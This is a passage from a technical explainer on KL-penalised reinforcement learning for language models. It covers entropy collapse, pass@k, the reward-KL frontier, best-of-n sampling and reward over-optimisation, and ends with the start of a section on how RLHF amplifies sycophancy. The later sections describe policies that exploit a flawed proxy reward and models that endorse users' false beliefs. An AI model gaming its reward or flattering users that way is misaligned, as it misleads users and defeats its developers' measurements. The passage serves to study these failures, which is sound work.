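|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.1, the unrestricted optimal policy would be nearly identical to the filtered model. The bigram model instead put 97% of its probability on one sequence. The pattern was similar for eight randomly generated base models.

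Dymetman attributes this to the combination of the model's limits and a small β. As β falls, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs any loss of resemblance to the base model, and the most accurate bigram policies are very concentrated.

That explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model can be correct every time only if each second token follows just one first token, so such a policy can use at most three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. The model's limits therefore force a drop from nine sequences to three, but not from three to one. By Dymetman's figures, the filtered model gives 000 about 33% of the probability and the three repeated-digit sequences about 51% between them. A policy that uses all three in the base model's proportions is thus 0.67 nats from the filtered model, while "always 000" is 1.11 nats away. Both are always correct, so the three-sequence policy scores higher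 on the objective at every positive β. A bigram model can represent this policy, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

Dymetman's comparison also makes the KL penalty look worse than it is. He notes that other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model, including one that minimises the forward KL divergence from it. But that policy is correct only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model, and few developers would accept so many errors in return for its variety.

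Large language models are much more flexible than bigram models, but Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered model. This limit is unlikely to explain what happens in the "1 or 2" task, because the base model already produces the required mixture of answers.

### When training takes the wrong path

In Dymetman's second case, the third token depends on both earlier ones (a *trigram* model), so the policy can now represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the base model with exact gradients still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. He gives no figures for this case, but the result shows that the starting point can determine where training ends, even when the objective and the model family are the same.

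Starting with a moderate penalty would help because the logit gradient widens the gap between two tied responses fastest while errors are still common. In the example with methods A and B, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 is right 95% of the time and still favours method A by 19 to 1. If training starts from that policy and reduces the error rate to 1% without a penalty, method A ends up about 42 times as likely as method B, compared with 220 times when training starts from the reference policy. The ratio grows less because most of the accuracy gain happened under a penalty strong enough to preserve it.

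The same low coefficient can produce quite different models depending on the path training takes. In a milder case, Li and colleagues' Qwen3 run at β = 0.04, the model strayed far from the optimum but eventually returned. Dymetman's runs at a small β had not returned after 8,000 steps.

### Why entropy falls during training

Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate the optimal policy, so researchers usually track entropy. It changes according to a simple rule, which *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives in a few lines:

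$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\log\pi(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y)\right).$$

Entropy falls when the responses that are already likely also gain log-probability fastest, because the covariance is then positive. It rises when training mostly promotes unlikely responses.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) connects this to the reward. When a policy has separate logits and takes plain gradient steps, the change in token entropy depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Early in training, a capable model's confident choices tend to be right, so likely tokens earn high advantages and entropy drops. The exact form of the covariance depends on the update rule. In ordinary policy-gradient training, each advantage is multiplied by the token's own probability, and this factor pushes the probabilities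 of tied responses apart. The natural policy gradient, a variant, lacks this factor, and Li and colleagues show that it leaves the odds between tied responses unchanged.

The account is less successful at predicting step-to-step changes in real runs. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured the covariance and the entropy change throughout GRPO training and found only weak rank correlations between them. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, since the derivation assumes plain gradient descent and practical training uses a different method. Shared weights could also weaken the relationship. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* shows that when responses have similar gradients, penalising the failed ones can lower the probability of every sampled response, including the successful ones.

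Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating validation performance R to entropy H over the course of a run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The curve suggests that a model buys performance with entropy, and that performance tops out at b − a when entropy reaches zero. When H is small, the curve is close to a straight line.

The fit is tempting to read as a law about exploration, but there's a duller explanation for some of it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a policy that is correct with probability ρ into three parts:

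$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\,H_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

Here h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, which is at most 0.69 nats, and the other two are the entropies among correct and among incorrect responses. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the entropy were 150 nats among incorrect responses and 50 among correct ones, raising accuracy from 40% to 95% would halve the total, from about 111 nats to 55, without reducing the variety of correct responses. Even a model that matched the filtered model exactly would therefore show a steep fall in entropy.

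A falling entropy curve is therefore weak evidence of collapse unless it separates correct responses from incorrect ones. But Huang and colleagues grant that a shift from incorrect to correct responses cannot by itself explain the loss of variety that other researchers have measured, and they propose noise as a further cause. Suppose two tied answers have probability 0.5 each, and a noisy update moves the split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. Each answer's average probability is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. These losses add up over many updates.

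To isolate the effect, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own samples with the same reward for every response, so there was nothing to learn. Entropy still declined. It also declined over the long run when every reward was −1, which might be expected to spread the probability out. Their proof requires entropy to be concave along each possible update, which may not hold for a real network, and these runs used a single seed. Li and colleagues' policies collapsed even with exact gradients, so noise isn't necessary for collapse. But noise may help explain why a few of the "1 or 2" runs settled on the answer that the base model favoured less.

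### What entropy bonuses did

In the 2025 and 2026 results described earlier, adding an entropy bonus to counter the loss of entropy during training clearly helped only when the coefficient was small and the responses were short.

Part of the difficulty is the size of the bonus relative to the reward. In terms of the logits, a per-token bonus with coefficient c works like an extra advantage of

$$-c\,\big(\log\pi(v) + H_t\big)$$

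for each token v, where H_t is the entropy at that position. Take a token with probability 1% at a position with an entropy of 0.5 nats. At c = 0.001, the value that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses for its entropy-bonus baseline, the extra advantage is 0.004. GRPO's advantages are typically around 1, so this bonus can hardly slow the drift towards likely tokens. At c = 0.05 it is 0.2, which is large enough to matter, but it promotes unlikely tokens whether or not they lead anywhere useful.

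*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term based on the entropy H_t to the advantage of the sampled token. It caps this term at a fraction of the original advantage and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Despite the name "entropy-based advantage", the term doesn't reward the policy for having high entropy. Without the cap, it would be the same for every token at a given position and would cancel out on average. With the cap, the term mainly changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages choices made at uncertain positions. This may help a model to reason, but it doesn't move the optimal policy towards greater variety as η does in the formula.

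Cui and colleagues proposed limiting the updates of the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* reproduces a version of this method that excludes about 2 tokens in 10,000 from the gradient.

### Variety across many samples

The most direct evidence of lost variety on reasoning tasks comes from *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1−p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 mostly measures how many problems a model can solve at all.

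Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts their advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' successful reasoning, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

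A hypothetical example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises that chance to 95% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 57% and pass@256 falls to 60%.

With an accurate checker, the optimal policy would never make that trade on the training problems, because it raises the chance of success on each one. So a fall in pass@k on those problems points to drift, noise or a model that cannot represent the optimum. The inference is weaker on new problems, because the formula doesn't cover prompts outside training, and a model could match the optimal policy on every training prompt and still generalise badly.

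Pass@k at large k can also reward lucky guesses. In some mathematics competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model whose answers vary widely benefits from this luck, while a trained model that repeats one wrong answer does not. A drop in pass@256 can therefore overstate how much problem-solving ability a model has lost in training.

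*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) challenges the idea that post-training is limited to what the base model can already do. Its method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result shows that falling pass@k isn't inevitable, but it doesn't fully rebut Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher. In the formula's terms, the guidance changes the policy that reinforcement learning starts from, and the reward can then amplify the new patterns.

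Huang and colleagues tested the penalty's role more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with and without a KL penalty, and measuring pass@k on other problem sets. The model trained without a penalty was more accurate on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on a much harder competition set. A strong penalty preserved more variety among correct responses but severely limited the gain in reward. The experiment covers one small model, and the settings list a single seed.

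## How much reward does a weaker penalty buy?

Lowering β raises the optimal policy's average reward, but each further nat of divergence buys less than the one before. At any given β, the exchange rate is exactly β units of reward per nat. The calculations below assume an accurate reward and no entropy bonus. (With a flawed reward model, true reward can fall while measured reward rises, which is the subject of the next section.)

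### The exchange rate

The formulas are simpler in terms of λ = 1/β. As λ increases, the optimal policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference change at these rates:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r).$$

The rates at which average reward and KL divergence change with λ both follow from log Z. Its first derivative with respect to λ is the average reward, and its second is the variance of the reward, so the average reward grows at rate Var(r). The KL divergence of the optimal policy is λE[r] − log Z, and its derivative is E[r] + λVar(r) − E[r] = λVar(r). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the reward gained per unit of KL divergence, which is 1/λ, or β.

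In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7:

| β | λ | Average reward | KL (nats) | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.535 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.581 | 0.25 | 0.0058 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.638 | 1.11 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.700 | 2.99 | 0.000002 |

Moving from the reference policy to β = 0.1 raises reward by an average of 0.18 units per nat of KL divergence. The average gain falls to 0.067 per nat between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, and to 0.033 between β = 0.05 and β = 0.01. At β = 0.01 the optimal policy gives C almost every time, so the variance of the reward is close to zero and lowering β further changes almost nothing.

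No other policy gets a better deal. If some policy earned more reward than the optimal policy at the same KL, it would also score higher on the objective, which is impossible. The optimal policies therefore trace out a frontier, the highest average reward available at each KL. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), also by Dymetman, shows exactly how much any other policy wastes. If a policy π has the same average reward as the optimal policy π\*, then

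$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For example, a policy that never gives B and gives C 40.6% of the time has an average reward of 0.581, the same as the optimum at β = 0.1. Its KL is 0.75 nats, compared with 0.25 for the optimum, and the extra 0.50 is its divergence from that optimum.

For a given average KL across prompts, using the same β for every prompt gives the highest average reward, because a small increase in KL then adds the same amount of reward on any prompt.

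### When rewards follow a normal distribution

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying its density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + s²/β. The KL between two such distributions is the squared shift divided by 2s², so

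$$\text{gain} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, as in Ziegler et al., the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gains 10 standard deviations and has a KL of 50 nats. At β = 0.01, the formulas give 100 standard deviations and 5,000 nats.

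The normal formula fails at small β because real rewards cannot follow a normal distribution arbitrarily far into the upper tail. The optimal policy's KL never exceeds −log of the total reference probability of the highest-reward responses. If the single best response has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the KL is at most 100 nats, but the normal formula gives a higher value once β falls below about 0.07.

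### A ceiling for every policy

The square root also appears in an upper bound that covers many other reward distributions. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter s if its tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, in the sense that for every λ,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda(r-m)}\right] \le \frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{2}.$$

No policy can score more than β log Z on the objective. Writing this out for an arbitrary policy π, subtracting the reference's average reward m and applying the sub-Gaussian condition gives

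$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - m \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive λ, so one can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2KL)/s. The bound is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - m \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this argument for normally distributed rewards, where the optimal policies reach the bound exactly. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the general sub-Gaussian version and points out that no training algorithm can beat it. Beating it requires a different reference policy that produces excellent responses more often. If the reference policy's rewards have a somewhat heavier upper tail, the bound gains a second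 term proportional to the KL itself.

### The square root in real training runs

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw this pattern two years before Mroueh's proof, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As they trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the reward model's score rose roughly in a straight line against √KL. They explained that, for small changes to a policy, reward should grow in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square. They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward.

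The guess was close. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the gain in expected reward is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. If the gain is plotted against that square root, the bound is a line whose slope depends on s, and a training run may follow a shallower line.

Korbak and colleagues listed the square-root relation among the findings their Bayesian account did not explain. The relation follows from the two rates above when the optimal policy is near the reference. When λ is small, the gain is about λ times the reward variance and the KL is about λ²/2 times that variance, so the gain is proportional to √KL whatever the shape of the reward distribution.

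It is less clear why trained models follow the same curve at such large KL. Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training stayed in the small-change regime, but a KL of tens of nats is a very large change to a distribution over whole responses. A response's reward may instead be the sum of many small contributions from its tokens, which would make rewards roughly normal, and the square-root curve would then hold over a much wider range of KL.

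The KL penalty had little effect on their results. With β set to 0.001 and KL typically below 100 nats, the penalty was typically less than 0.1 units of reward. Their curves therefore show a policy moving away from the reference during training, not the optimal policies at different values of β.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient β and plotted each trained model's reward against its KL on held-out prompts. Reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training. Comparing two runs at neighbouring values of β may therefore reveal little about the frontier between reward and KL.

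### Correct or incorrect responses

With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, average reward is simply accuracy. If the reference policy is correct with probability q, the optimal policy's accuracy μ and its KL are

$$\mu = \frac{q\,e^{\lambda}}{1-q+q\,e^{\lambda}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{q} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-q}.$$

Dymetman derives both formulas. As β shrinks, the KL approaches a ceiling of −log q, which is the filtered model's KL. For a reference accuracy of 10%, the ceiling is 2.30 nats:

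| β | λ | Accuracy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 85.8% | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 94.3% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Accuracy rises by 22 percentage points between β = 1 and β = 0.5, and by less than 6 between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1. (Inverting the first formula gives the β for a target accuracy, which a later section takes up.)

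The table also shows that s in the square-root bound can be larger than the standard deviation of the reward. That standard deviation is 0.3 under the reference, and using it as s would limit the gain at β = 0.5 to 0.27, but the actual gain is 0.35. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound always holds with s = 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.45 at the same β.

The ceiling is low because it depends only on how often the reference is correct, not on how long the responses are. A reference accuracy of 50% gives a ceiling of 0.69 nats, and even 0.1% gives only 6.9 nats. This makes KL a useful diagnostic. Suppose training raises accuracy on a prompt from 10% to 94.3% and the trained model's KL is 20 nats. The optimal policy reaches that accuracy with a KL of only 1.96 nats, so by the identity above, the other 18 nats come from changes in *which* correct and incorrect responses the model gives. Those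 changes did not improve accuracy, though some may be harmless.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

*Best-of-n* sampling gets more reward without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. This procedure also defines a policy, with its own KL divergence from the reference.

If no two responses share a reward and the model almost never gives the same response twice, that KL is easy to calculate. Rank the reference's responses by reward and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so

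$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact in all cases, is only an upper bound on the KL. With two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. For long responses the formula is usually accurate, because its error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the reference policy's most likely response.

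The next table compares best-of-n with the optimal policy at the same KL when rewards follow a normal distribution. Gains and β are in units of the reward's standard deviation, and the win rate is the probability of scoring higher than a random response from the reference policy.

| n | KL (nats) | Matching β | Gain: best-of-n | Gain: optimal | Win rate: best-of-n | Win rate: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
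| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.29 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the highest possible gain in every row. The matching values of β are surprisingly high. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's KL is 50 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10²² samples to reach the same KL. Commonly used coefficients therefore give optimal policies with a much higher KL than best-of-n can reach in practice.

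Best-of-n has the higher win rate in every row even though it has the lower average reward. Win rate depends only on which response is better, while the KL-regularised optimum maximises average reward, which also depends on the margin. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest possible win rate at each KL, which is the usual KL-regularised optimum with the reward replaced by its rank u. Best-of-n trails that policy by less than one percentage point at every n, and the gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%.

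This may partly explain why, in several experiments that Beirami and colleagues mention, best-of-n had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than models trained with a KL penalty. Those models were trained to maximise average reward rather than win rate, and they may also have fallen short of the optimum for their own objective.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate is the better measure for open-ended tasks. Human comparisons show which response people prefer, and Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond that ordering. Their argument is somewhat weaker if the Bradley–Terry formula fits well, because the size of a reward difference is then informative too. For correct-or-incorrect rewards, the choice of measure hardly matters, since the win rate is 50% plus half the gain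 in accuracy.

### When best-of-n is exactly optimal

Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of a response by a power of its rank, uⁿ⁻¹, while the KL-regularised optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β). The two policies coincide if these factors are proportional. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, when no two responses tie, this happens only if the fraction of responses with reward at most r is

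$$P(\text{reward} \le r) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right) \quad\text{for } r \le b,$$

where b is the highest possible reward. Most responses then score a little below the maximum, and progressively fewer score much worse. If the average shortfall is 1 unit, best-of-11 is the optimal policy at β = 0.1.

This theorem doesn't cover correct-or-incorrect rewards, because many responses receive the same reward. But if best-of-n breaks ties at random, it still matches a KL-regularised optimum exactly. Both policies keep the reference's proportions among correct responses and among incorrect ones, so they are identical when β is chosen to give the same accuracy. If the reference has accuracy q, best-of-n has accuracy 1 − (1−q)ⁿ. With a reference accuracy of 10%, best-of-22 is correct 90% of the time and is identical to the optimal policy at β ≈ 0.23. Its KL from the reference is 1.76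 nats, whereas the usual best-of-n formula gives 2.14.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that the divergence per token between the two policies tends to zero as responses get longer, if each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum over neighbouring tokens. The total divergence may not tend to zero, and the result requires n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens needs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n, but it contains the factor exp(2M/β) for rewards between −M and M, so it is informative only when n is very large.

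Soft best-of-n, a small change to the method, removes the need for special conditions. It picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the best. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, its average reward falls short of the optimal policy's by a fraction of at most M/(M+n), where M = e^(1/β)/Z − 1. In the correct-or-incorrect example at β = 0.2, M is 8.4, so with 100 samples the shortfall is less than 8%.

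### Variety does not appear on the frontier

A plot of reward against KL does not show how varied a policy's good responses are. In the three-response example, KL rises steadily from 0 to 0.25, 1.11 and 2.99 nats as β falls. Entropy first rises from 0.75 to 1.06, because the optimal policy moves away from the reference's most likely response, and then falls to 0.98 and 0.002. Gui and colleagues similarly found that response length varied widely between models in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

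Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and gives the three correct responses in the reference's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the time. Their KLs are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. The frontier includes a better policy than either, which is correct 98% of the time, keeps the reference's proportions and has a KL of only 0.60 nats, but training may not find it.

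The frontier can even rank policies in the wrong order for someone who wants variety. In the earlier example with two correct methods, the filtered model (95% method A, 5% method B) has a KL of 0.92 nats. Dropping method B raises the KL to 0.97, while using each method half the time raises it to 1.75. All three policies are always correct, so on a plot of reward against KL, the policy that has lost a method is close to the frontier and the most varied policy is the furthest from it.

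## What happens when the reward is an imperfect proxy?

Lowering β increases whatever the reward measures, mistakes included. Write a response's proxy reward as r = v + ε, where v is its true reward and ε is the error. The earlier formula for how fast the average reward grows with λ = 1/β is a special case of one that holds for any quantity g:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, r).$$

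Taking g to be the true reward, and then the error, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v] = \mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Cov}(v,\varepsilon), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\varepsilon] = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Cov}(v,\varepsilon).$$

If the errors are independent of the true reward, the covariance is zero and both averages rise as β falls. Suppose v and ε are independent and normal under the reference policy, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The optimal policy then gains 1/β in true reward and 0.25/β in error. A fifth of the measured gain is error at every β, but lowering β never reduces the true reward.

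For the true reward to fall, higher-scoring responses must be worse on average among those the policy currently gives. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 89.9% of the time (proxy and true reward both 0), a good one 10% of the time (both 1), and an exploit 0.1% of the time, with a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of −1. The optimal policies are:

| β | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
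|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 23.1% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 44.6% | 1.2% | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 80.7% | 6.0% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 40.2% | 59.7% | 1.30 | −0.19 | 4.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.50 | −0.99 | 6.86 |

As β decreases, true reward peaks at about 0.76, near β = 0.22, and then collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising. The two rewards correlate at 0.97 under the reference policy, so the proxy would look excellent if tested only on that policy's responses.

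### The 2022 over-optimisation experiments

Tracing such a curve for a real language model would take an enormous number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons that the gold model had labelled, then optimised a policy against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n sampling.

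The gold reward rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL, and constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

By these formulas, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

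Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given KL but no measurable extra gold reward, so the additional proxy reward was essentially all error. The penalty therefore affected gold reward much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and that PPO already limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) infer in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that it may not matter much whether the regularisation is explicit or implicit, as long as there is some. That is plausible for the trade-off between KL and true reward, but the evidence is one set of runs with one policy size and one proxy size.

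### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A dataset records the winner in each of M pairs. Then no policy built from the data, with an average KL of at most K from a reference that ignores the rewards, can gain more than

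$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from K is the square-root ceiling of the previous section. The limit from M comes from the number of relevant responses in the dataset. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response in the dataset. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most s√(2 log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

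The proof that a policy can come close to this ceiling starts with about √(2M) responses. Comparing every pair uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and returns the best one. Picking one out of e^K uses at most K nats. When K and the data are both large, the gain approaches s√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough responses.

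Because of the logarithm, reward increases only slowly with more data. With p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 13.3 nats and a gain of 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons support 15.6 nats and a gain of 5.6. For normally distributed proxy rewards with standard deviation s, the earlier formulas give β ≈ 0.19s and β ≈ 0.18s for these divergences, so a tenfold increase in data justifies only a slightly weaker penalty. In this model, supporting the 50 nats that the optimal policy reaches at β = 0.1s would take about 3 × 10²¹ comparisons.

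The theorem sets an upper limit on true reward but does not predict that true reward will fall. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so optimising it too hard stops raising true reward but does not lower it. True reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong. The theoretical model also omits the main purpose of a reward model, scoring responses that nobody has compared, so its constants should not be taken literally.

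The experiments test how M affects the highest achievable gain. The researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. Gold rewards were not normally distributed on the four prompts the team examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not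 fully met.

These results rule out fast growth with M much more firmly than they establish that the growth follows √(log M). A linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. Over the range tested, the two curves differ in shape by only about 4% of their total rise. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better, and the difference was statistically significant.

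Best-of-n is not the KL-regularised optimum, so Aouad and colleagues also weighted each prompt's 8,192 responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy directly. The fits were nearly identical, at 99.1%, 98.9% and 97.0% for the three sizes. This is a good test of the formula for π* because it avoids the training failures described earlier. But a policy that only reweights 8,192 samples cannot be more than 9 nats from equal weighting, so the test doesn't cover the far larger divergences that the optimal policy reaches at low coefficients. The researchers also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer would not have been able to do.

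### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how a systematic bias in the reward makes language models more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let g be any measure of a behaviour, such as 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Averaging g over the optimal policy and subtracting its average under the reference gives an exact formula for the change:

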